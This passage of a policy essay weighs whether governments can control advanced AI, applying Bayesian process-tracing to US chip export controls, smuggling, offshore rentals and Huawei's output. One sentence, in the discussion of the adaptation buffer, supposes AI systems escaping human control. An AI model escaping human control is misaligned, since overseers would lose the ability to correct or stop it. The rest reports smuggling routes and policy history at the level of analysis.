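Anthropic tried to use such a buffer in 2026, when it gave selected software makers early access to its Mythos model so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. A ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August 2026 describes the effort at Microsoft. In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. Engineers could not patch bugs as fast as the model found them, and a manager described "a mad dash" to catch up. Early access gave Microsoft useful warning, but Microsoft has far more engineers than a hospital or a water company, and its customers still have to install the patches.

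How long the buffer lasts is disputed. Toner writes that an ability that needed a world-class cluster will often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. The "few months" in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay is the time until the public can use a comparable model on anyone's hardware. Attackers can rent computers, so the shorter figure is often the relevant one, and it leaves very little time to rebuild a hospital's computer systems. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. She is also less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

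### What the two verdicts predict

Writers who reach either verdict expect control to weaken. The pessimists think it already fails and that trying harder would not help much. Those who see control as time-limited think that serious controls work now and that governments can prolong their effect. None of them gives precise forecasts, so the dates and figures below are again rough.

If the pessimistic verdict is right, chip controls will make no lasting difference to the gap between American and Chinese models. The lag of around six months should not have grown by the end of 2027, even if Washington enforces the controls strictly. Under the time-limited verdict, strict controls will widen the gap at first, but it will narrow again, perhaps around 2030, as training gets cheaper and China makes more of its own chips. The forecast for 2027 is therefore the same under the time-limited and optimistic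 verdicts, and only later results can show which is right.

The chokepoints in chipmaking are a poor test of the pessimistic verdict, because its supporters expect capable models to spread even if Huawei stays far behind Nvidia. Only those who think export controls speed up China's chip industry have to predict that Huawei will produce much more than 2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2027. Supporters of the time-limited verdict expect the chokepoints to last into the 2030s unless governments let the manufacturing equipment spread. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

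If the pessimistic verdict is right, smuggled chips and hidden sites will supply at least a quarter of a restricted country's AI computing power, the share that would count against the optimists. Under the time-limited verdict, that share can stay small while the number of untracked chips grows and the number needed for a dangerous model falls. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a model that now takes 32,000 H100s to train in ninety days would take about 400 four years later. If it still took several thousand in 2030, control would be expiring more slowly than the time-limited verdict implies.

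If the pessimistic verdict is right, leading companies will obey rules that are cheap to follow, but they will escape expensive ones by moving their training, or lose customers to developers beyond the law's reach. If the time-limited verdict is right, these companies will obey, but dangerous abilities will increasingly come from developers too small for the law to cover. A clear example would be a model trained with well under 10²⁶ operations that had an ability for which regulators had required safeguards in a larger model. If no such model appeared by 2030, that would favour the optimists.

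According to the pessimistic verdict, neither Washington nor Beijing will accept a limit that the other can check, even after a serious shock. If they signed an agreement with such limits and it held for several years, that verdict would be wrong. According to the time-limited verdict, a treaty could work if they signed it soon, but would fail if they signed it after someone had published a dangerous model's weights, however sincere both sides were.

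Weak enforcement is poor evidence for choosing between these two verdicts, because control would be lost under either one if governments sell the restricted chips, delay their laws and build no system for tracking hardware. A useful test would require at least one government to seriously enforce a costly control for several years.

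## How much a single event can show

A test of that kind takes years. Until then, people have to judge from single events, such as a veto, a summit or a new Chinese model, and nearly all of these could happen whichever of the three verdicts is correct. An event is evidence for one verdict only to the extent that it was more likely to happen if that verdict is correct than if one of the others is.

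The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event favours one verdict over another. It is the estimated probability of the event if one verdict is true, divided by its estimated probability if a rival verdict is true. An event with a 60 percent chance if the optimists are right and a 20 percent chance if the pessimists are right has a ratio of 3 in the optimists' favour. A ratio of 1 means that the event does not help to choose between the two verdicts, however important it was in other ways.

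How strongly evidence supports an explanation depends on which rival explanation it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, show this with a Chilean tax reform. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield had argued that the president pressured the opposition into accepting by linking the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Government sources told her that the right had blocked the same change several times before. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence 1,000 times more probable under her explanation than under one based on Chile's consensual institutions, because those institutions had not changed. But they judged it only about twice as probable as under a third explanation, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

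Much of the evidence about AI policy consists of statements by people with a stake in it. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the fact that a source made a claim as the evidence, rather than the claim itself. A chip company that wants to sell to China would probably say that export controls had failed whether or not they had, so its statement is little evidence that they failed (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

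### Bayes' rule for three verdicts

Bayes' rule combines the evidence with what a person believed beforehand. For two verdicts, the odds after an event equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For three, the rule is:

P(V | E) = P(V) × P(E | V) ÷ [the sum of P(V) × P(E | V) over all three verdicts]

P(V) is the probability of a verdict before the event, P(E | V) is the probability of the event if that verdict is true, and P(V | E) is the probability of the verdict after the event. Dividing by the sum makes the three new probabilities total 1.

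Three verdicts can be paired in three ways, but the ratios for any two pairs determine the third. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, compares this to weighing fruit with peanuts. Someone who knows how many peanuts balance a watermelon and how many balance a cantaloupe also knows how the two melons compare in weight.

The rule requires verdicts that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. As claims about capacity, the three verdicts exclude one another but don't cover every possibility. Controls might fail today and work later, once engineers have built chips that reliably report how people use them, or they might work for frontier training and fail for small models. Bennett notes that nobody can be sure a list of explanations is complete, so people who use this method never give any explanation a probability of 100 percent. If a better explanation turns up, they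 add it to the list and redo the calculation.

A person also has to choose the starting probabilities. One option is to make them equal, because someone with no reason to prefer one verdict should not favour any. Fairfield and Charman also accept basing them on background knowledge, or publishing only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own starting probabilities. People who start with very different probabilities may still agree on which way an event should shift them.

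### Four kinds of test

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to explain single events from the evidence within them. In *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, Van Evera (1997) sorts the method's tests by two properties of the prediction being tested. A prediction is certain if it must hold when the theory is true, and unique if no other known theory makes it. Both are matters of degree, and combining them gives four tests.

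A hoop test checks a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect must have been in the state on the day of the murder, so one who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in the state proves very little. A smoking-gun test checks a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost surely guilty, but one seen without it could still be guilty. A doubly decisive test can establish either guilt or innocence, as film from a bank's security camera can. A straw-in-the-wind test provides only weak evidence, whether the prediction holds or fails. Van Evera's example is the prediction that if Hitler ordered the Holocaust, a written order would probably exist. No such order has turned up, yet historians agree that he ordered it. Van Evera says that most predictions in political science are of this kind.

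*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out how each test result affects rival explanations, and illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun for his plan to harm the horse if it would be extraordinary for him to carry one, but only a straw in the wind if it would be somewhat odd. The category therefore depends on how unusual the investigator already believes it is to carry such a knife.

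Fairfield and Charman think the four names are unnecessary, because evidence varies in strength and "pass" and "fail" hide how much. They would estimate the probabilities directly. Illustrative figures show what each test looks like in those terms.

| Test | Probability of finding the evidence if the theory is true | Probability if a rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
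| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 for the theory | 1.5 for the rival |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 for the theory | 4 for the rival |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 for the theory | 1.2 for the rival |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 for the theory | 19 for the rival |

The smoking-gun figures come from an earlier example of Bennett's. Fairfield and Charman object that a ratio of 4 is too small to count as a smoking gun, and suggest calling evidence decisive at a ratio of around 1,000. Collier himself warned against taking the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommended using them together with Bayesian methods. The names are still convenient for saying whether finding the evidence or failing to find it would be more informative.

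### An invented inspection

Suppose two rival states might admit each other's inspectors to a data centre in a given year. The numbers in this example are invented. Each of the three verdicts starts with a probability of one third. The probability that the states admit inspectors is 0.4 if the optimistic verdict is true, 0.2 if control is possible only for a time, and 0.05 if the pessimistic verdict is true.

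| Verdict | Probability of a visit | Belief after a visit | Belief after no visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.4 | 62% | 26% |
| Pessimistic | 0.05 | 8% | 40% |
| Time-limited | 0.2 | 31% | 34% |

Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out. After a visit, the probability of the optimistic verdict is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.2), or about 62 percent. After a year without a visit, it is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.95 + 0.8), or about 26 percent.

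A visit would change beliefs a great deal. The absence of one would change them much less, because even the optimists thought a visit would probably not happen that year.

A person with different starting beliefs would reach different probabilities. A sceptic who began with 10 percent on the optimistic verdict, 60 percent on the pessimistic and 30 percent on the time-limited would move to about 31, 23 and 46 percent after a visit. The sceptic would now think the time-limited verdict the most likely, instead of the pessimistic one.

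Separating will from capacity makes the example more useful. For a visit to happen, both states must want one, and they must then find a way to let inspectors check the computers without exposing military or commercial secrets. Each probability of a visit is the product of the probabilities of these two steps.

| Verdict | Both states want a visit | They can arrange one, if they want it | Visit happens |
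|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Time-limited | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A visit favours the optimistic verdict over the pessimistic one by a ratio of 5 on will and 1.6 on capacity, or 8 combined. If both states tried to arrange a visit and could not, the evidence on will would still favour the optimistic verdict by 5, but the evidence on capacity would favour the pessimistic one by 2.5. The combined ratio would favour the optimistic verdict by 2 even though no inspection took place, and reporting only that figure would hide the bad news about capacity. If one state had refused from the start, there would be no evidence about capacity and only weak evidence about will, favouring the pessimistic verdict by 1.8.

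### The grades

For the events of 2023 to 2026, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence, a ratio from 3 to 10 is moderate, and a ratio above 10 is strong. Each event gets one grade for capacity and another for will. A grade depends on which verdicts are being compared, so they have to be stated with it. The invented visit, for example, is moderate evidence for the optimistic verdict over the pessimistic one, but weak evidence for the optimistic verdict over the time-limited one.

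The cut-offs come from a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised and psychologists later adapted. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II* prints the adapted version, which has further grades above 30 and above 100. Political events rarely justify ratios that high, and nobody could estimate them reliably. The same paper points out that a ratio of 2.5 is nearly as good as one of 3.5, so an event shouldn't get special weight for falling just above a cut-off. *Bayesian alternatives for common null-hypothesis significance tests in psychiatry* adds that no fixed scale suits every subject, because an implausible claim needs more evidence than a plausible one.

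Evidence called "strong" here is also modest. If someone thinks two verdicts are equally likely, a ratio of 3 raises the probability of the favored one to 75 percent, and a ratio of 10 raises it to 91 percent. Three separate events, each with a ratio of 10, would be needed to reach the level that Fairfield and Charman call decisive.

The grades are judgements, because nobody can look up how often rival states have inspected each other's AI data centres. Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers can make vague opinions look precise. They think numbers are useful mainly for locating a disagreement. Two people who reach different conclusions can find out whether they started from different beliefs, trusted different sources, or disagreed about what a verdict predicts.

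Supporters of each verdict could dispute the invented figures. A pessimist could say that 0.05 is too low, because states might open one harmless site for show. If the figure were 0.2, the optimists' ratio would fall from 8 to 2 and the evidence from moderate to weak. An optimist could say that 0.4 is too high, because trust between rivals takes decades. If the figure were 0.1, a year without a visit would hardly count against the optimists, but a visit would favour them over the pessimists by a ratio of only 2. Someone who thinks control is time-limited could refuse to give a single figure, because a visit seems much more probable before anyone publishes a dangerous model's weights than afterwards. These objections are all reasonable, so long as the person making them keeps to the new figure whether or not a visit takes place.

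### Errors of inference

People often count linked events as if they were separate. In the invented example, one year without a visit favours the pessimistic verdict over the optimistic one by a factor of about 1.6. If five such years were independent, their combined ratio would be about 10, which is nearly strong evidence. But a single cause, such as hostility between the two governments, could prevent a visit in all five, so one year without a visit makes another more probable under every verdict. If that probability rose from 0.6 to 0.85 under the optimistic verdict and from 0.95 to 0.98 under the pessimistic one, the second year would multiply the ratio by less than 1.2.

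Events can be linked in this way even if neither caused the other. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a story that a newspaper had published seven months earlier. The interview cannot have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it, so the two together are weaker evidence than two independent sources. Similarly, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul commitments came from the same series of summits, so they are not two independent signs of a will to act. Linked events can be considered in any order, as long as each estimate takes account of the events already counted.

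Another error is choosing events to fit a verdict already reached, since such events can usually be found. Van Evera criticises older work in international relations for "arguing by example". Examples are evidence only if they at least roughly represent the whole record or are detailed enough to make a proper case study. Anyone who cites the veto of California's SB 1047 to show that states will not regulate AI also has to count the signing of SB 53 a year later.

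A common remedy is to test a theory only on evidence that its author had not seen. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian foundations of iterative research in qualitative social science*, reject this rule. In their view, when a researcher learned a fact does not affect how well a theory explains it. They see the danger in theories tailored to known facts, and they give such theories a low starting probability. Suppose a stranger shuffles a pack of cards and you draw the six of spades. If the stranger is a magician who forces people to take that card, the draw was almost certain, while by chance it had a probability of 1 in 52. But before the draw, you had no more reason to suspect the six of spades than any other card. The magician theory therefore has 52 equally plausible versions, one for each card, and each gets only 1/52 of the theory's starting probability, which cancels the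 apparent advantage.

The logic is sound, but applying it requires people to estimate how probable an event was while ignoring that they know it happened. That is hard to do honestly for an event as famous as DeepSeek's release of R1, so forecasts published beforehand are more useful in practice than Fairfield and Charman's argument implies.

Treating an unenforced policy as a failed one is also a mistake. Van Evera calls a test unfair if it lacks the conditions the theory requires. The optimistic verdict requires serious enforcement, so BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left open whether worldwide licensing would have kept chips out of China. The ratio for capacity is 1, because an unenforced rule stops nothing under any of the verdicts, but the decision is still evidence about will. Optimists cannot use this defence forever, because, as Van Evera adds, a theory whose conditions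 never hold applies only to an imaginary world. If governments never seriously applied a costly control, the optimists might be right about capacity, but it would make no practical difference.

Finally, people can stretch a verdict until it predicts every outcome. Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, calls the results "omni-predictions" and gives the example of religious explanations in which good fortune is God's reward, disaster is God's punishment and anything else is a mystery. People can stretch all three verdicts this way. An optimist can blame every failure on a lack of will, and a pessimist can call every success temporary. Someone who thinks control is time-limited can say after a success that time has not run out, and after a failure that it has.

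A verdict stretched to fit every outcome equally well can't give any of them a high probability, because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes must total 1. By the end of 2027, the lag between American and Chinese models will have grown, stayed about the same or shrunk. A verdict that fits all three equally well gives each a probability of one third. Suppose a more specific verdict gives 0.7 to growth, 0.2 to no change and 0.1 to shrinkage. If the lag grows, the result favors the specific verdict by 2.1 to 1. If the lag shrinks, the result favors the vague verdict by 3.3 to 1, but only because the specific verdict made a risky prediction that turned out to be wrong.

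Van Evera still allows people to repair a verdict after a failure by narrowing its claims to exclude the case that went wrong. If a control on small models failed, for example, an optimist could say instead that governments can control only frontier training. That might well be true, but the optimist would no longer be claiming that governments can protect people from models that run on a few ordinary chips.

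## Can chips be kept from a determined rival?

American controls on chip sales to China are the longest test so far of whether a government can govern advanced AI. Before the controls began in October 2022, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so keeping them in place has a real financial cost. Washington has enforced some of the controls seriously and others hardly at all, so comparing them can show what effect enforcement has.

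### From the A100 to the Diffusion Rule

The controls on chipmaking tools are older than the controls on chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) dates them to 2018, when Washington began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML selling an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which would otherwise have had its first one in 2019. The rule of October 2022 barred sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, and extended the tool controls to other advanced chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar restrictions on equipment.

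The part about chips covered only those that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. So Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its products and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 did arithmetic about as fast as the banned H100. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department noticed its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the meantime. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s.

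The October 2023 rules set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed and required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best chip at the time, but its plentiful fast memory made it good at running trained models. China had bought nearly 1.5 million H20s by April 2025.

In December 2024, BIS (2024) restricted more chipmaking tools and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory. These stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough that it doesn't have to wait. AI chips depend heavily on this memory, and few companies make it.

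The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered chip exports to the rest of the world, through which chips were reaching China. It sorted countries into three tiers. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the rule, counted 120 countries facing a cap on chip imports, including close partners such as Israel, India and Singapore. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts each cap at roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice that for a country that adopted controls like America's. Cloud companies that the US government had vetted could build beyond the cap.

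BIS said in May 2025 that it would replace the rule instead of enforcing it, and then took eighteen months to do so. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule's caps might have stopped much of this. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Even if each chip were no better than an H100 and Megaspeed had divided them between two countries, they would have exceeded both countries' basic three-year caps.

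The retreat from the Diffusion Rule also left lawyers unsure whether the 2023 requirement for foreign subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told its clients.

### Chips that Beijing would not buy

Washington changed its policy on direct sales to China several times in the same period. It required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and promised in July to grant them. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls.

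In December 2025 President Trump announced the sale to China of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. In January, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Nvidia could send China no more than half the volume it shipped to American customers, and the seller had to show that buyers would check who used the chips remotely. The government collected a quarter of the revenue as a tariff on chips passing through the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

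Kumar and Sahu, in *Where Are They Now*, report that ten approved Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 H200s. They call this a marginal concession compared with what American companies are building. It looks much larger next to what China can make. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so 750,000 of them would nearly equal Huawei's whole output for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of an H100, multiplied by the number of chips.)

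Beijing refused the offer. In January it directed agents to block H200 imports, and officials told companies to buy the chips only if necessary. As of mid-May, Nvidia had still not sold one, according to Brookings. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to try and develop their own". Beijing now seems more likely to be protecting Chinese chipmakers than bargaining. The Council on Foreign Relations had interpreted its earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get better chips, which was plausible in December 2025, but Beijing kept refusing for months after Washington offered them.

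Nvidia did eventually sell China some licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. These sales came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected, that would be about 96,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, even though it had the US government's approval, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

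Beijing has turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell, which makes the export controls harder to judge. If the lag between American and Chinese models has grown by the end of 2027, some of the growth will be due to those refusals.

### The rule on offshore data centres

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally legally rent advanced chips abroad, including chips they could not buy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese customers often sign contracts for five to seven years.

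The rule of 16 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington thinks the risk of diversion to China is high. American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for chips in a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units on Rhodium Group's figures, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A Chinese developer that needed 32,000 H100s for a frontier training run would have to split the run among more than 40 data centres to stay under it, but the rule adds together the capacity of centres that operate as one.

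The rule has weak points. It applies only when the exporter knows how the buyer will use the chips, so a Chinese developer that rents through a front company may escape notice. It also exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Chips that recommend videos can also train a language model, and the two jobs look much the same from outside a data centre. The first real evidence of how well the rule works will come after 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period for existing services to get a licence ends.

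BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of Chinese chips, called this "unprecedented" and took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China, resigned following reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. If it took a scandal to overcome the Commerce Department's resistance, the political will behind the rule could weaken again once the scandal fades.

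### How much gets through

ChinaTalk counted the computing power available to Chinese companies by source. Company filings made the legal sales fairly easy to estimate. For smuggled and rented chips, its analyst ran a simulation that picked a random value for each uncertain quantity, repeated this many thousands of times, and recorded the range of totals.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
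|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. A second ChinaTalk analyst started from the amount of work Chinese models do and also arrived at 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk admits this method involved a lot of guessing.

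Chinese companies bought or rented about half of the total legally under US rules. The rental figure is the least certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a lower bound of about 670,000 H100-equivalents, the sum of deals that journalists have confirmed. The upper bound is 9 million, which is everything King could find for rent worldwide minus what American frontier developers use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound. Cloud companies could easily narrow the range, but when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones how much of their computing serves Chinese firms, none would say.

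Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs, and Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models on them. ChinaTalk doubts that these chips are much use for such runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and data centres abroad. But in a training run the chips mostly exchange data with each other, inside the same data centre, so this delay seems unlikely to matter much.

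Smuggling is the best-studied illegal route. A buyer outside China, often a shell company or a small cloud provider, orders servers and sends some or all of them on to China. Resellers there sell them fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't prohibit the trade. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also reported 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

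Epoch AI combined two estimates of all chip smuggling up to the end of 2025. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of resellers in China by how much each seemed to sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling remains undiscovered. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of the smuggled volume, but thinks the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

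The largest known case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its founders and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The charges have not been proved, and the indictment explicitly alleges only that servers worth $510 million reached China.

Less is certain about Megaspeed. The company imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 are unexplained, and under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none of them went to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all export rules. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not.

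This evidence counts against the optimistic verdict. It predicted that smugglers could move only a few hundred chips at a time, but the Supermicro case alone may have involved 80,000. It also put smuggled chips at no more than a quarter of a restricted country's AI computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of the computing power inside China. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips to the total lowers the share to about 23 percent, so whether the estimate exceeds a quarter depends on whether rented chips count as part of China's computing power.

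A shell company gave Huawei another illegal route around the controls. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC filled the shell company's orders for nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of a chip, and the dies ended up with Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks most or even all of Huawei's leading chips in those years may have contained TSMC dies. Huawei chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk credits to Chinese companies. If most of them contain TSMC dies, the illegal routes together have supplied more than half of the computing power inside China.

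Chinese companies still report shortages of computing power. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on visits to several of them in 2026, concludes that these shortages were holding them back. One estimate suggested that OpenAI alone had about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may sit unused. Companies could still be short of chips, because many of the idle ones seem to belong to state-owned firms, such as telecoms companies, that run their data centres badly.

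### What China can make itself

China has to smuggle and rent chips because it makes few good ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent under generous assumptions.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory explains much of this. Huawei is building half of its 2026 chips with slower memory. Another 510,000 chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips. If Huawei had to rely on it entirely, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips get more computing out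 of each unit of memory, and that advantage is also growing. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as China made for it, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The ban on extreme ultraviolet machines limits the processors themselves. SMIC has to use older machines and print each fine layer in several passes, which is slow and produces more defects. In its newest process, only about 20 percent of the chips work, according to Kumar and Sahu. AI Frontiers argues that without the ban, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Nobody can verify this, but SMIC was about to buy one of the machines, and the Chinese government had strong reasons to pay for more.

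Some analysts rate China's potential more highly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei if they used all their advanced capacity to do so. But most of those dies could not become finished AI chips without memory.

Critics say the controls are driving China to build the industry Washington fears. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Kumar and Sahu put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 percent in 2025, up from under 10 percent in 2020. Analysts at Bernstein, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in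 the coming years.

These are all shares of a market that two governments have been closing to imports, so Huawei's share would rise even if it made no more chips than before. The critics are probably right that the ban on finished chips helps Huawei, because it removes the competitor that Chinese customers prefer. But the controls on tools and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make to meet that demand. So far the limits on supply have mattered more. That could change in the 2030s if China develops its own lithography machines, as people who think control is time-limited would expect.

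### Which leaks could enforcement have closed?

Better-drafted rules would have stopped the sale of H800s, and BIS knew about the problem for eleven months before it acted. The US government deliberately allowed the sale of H20s and let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. None of this is evidence that chips can't be controlled.

The illegal dies came from one foundry, TSMC, through one shell company. A January 2025 rule requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they have good evidence otherwise. If a version of this rule had existed earlier, it would probably have caught orders for millions of dies.

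Smuggling is harder to assess. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power in the diversion cases that Epoch AI lists. If that is typical, inspectors could stop most smuggling by watching a few very large buyers. But investigators and journalists are most likely to find large cases, and small sellers may account for much of the smuggling that isn't on the list.

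The United States has not tried very hard to stop chip smuggling. CNAS found that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. CNAS proposed that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip changes hands, that chip companies add software to confirm a chip is outside China, and that Congress pay whistleblowers. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are, was still before Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Enforcement has since improved a little. BIS announced about $420 million in penalties for semiconductor smuggling to China in the year to mid-2026.

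Even serious enforcement would not cut China off from chips completely. The United States cannot recover chips that are already in China, and the Chinese authorities have no reason to help it find them. Sellers who move a few dozen chips at a time, some labelled as tea or toys, would be expensive to catch. A Chinese developer with a convincing front company will sometimes rent a cluster. Chinese factories will keep making weaker chips with the tools they have.

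### Capacity and will

The grades below compare the optimistic verdict with the pessimistic one. The numbers are likelihood ratios.

| Event | Capacity | Will |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chipmaking tools and memory | Weak, for the optimistic (2) | Moderate, for the optimistic (3) |
| Smuggling up to 2025 | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.5) | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.5) |
| Diffusion Rule abandoned | None (1) | Moderate, for the pessimistic (3) |
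| H20 and H200 sales approved | None (1) | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.5) |
| Rule of November 2026 | None yet (1) | Weak, for the optimistic (2) |

If the optimists are right about capacity, the probability that Huawei's output would still be below 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 was about 0.9. For the pessimists, 0.45 seems fair, because their case is about the spread of models and many of them would have expected the same result. The result is stronger evidence against the narrower claim that controls speed up China's chip industry. Someone who believed that claim should have given such a low figure a probability of perhaps 0.15. The optimists' probability is six times as high, which makes the evidence moderate.

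Because Washington did not enforce the rules seriously, large-scale smuggling was fairly likely whichever side is right, with a probability of perhaps 0.4 if the optimists are right and 0.6 if the pessimists are. Had enforcement been serious, smuggling on this scale would count heavily against the optimists. A pessimist could object that this excuses the optimists too easily, because four years is long enough for a government to find the money. That is a good argument, but it concerns the government's will to enforce the rules, so it is included under will in the table.

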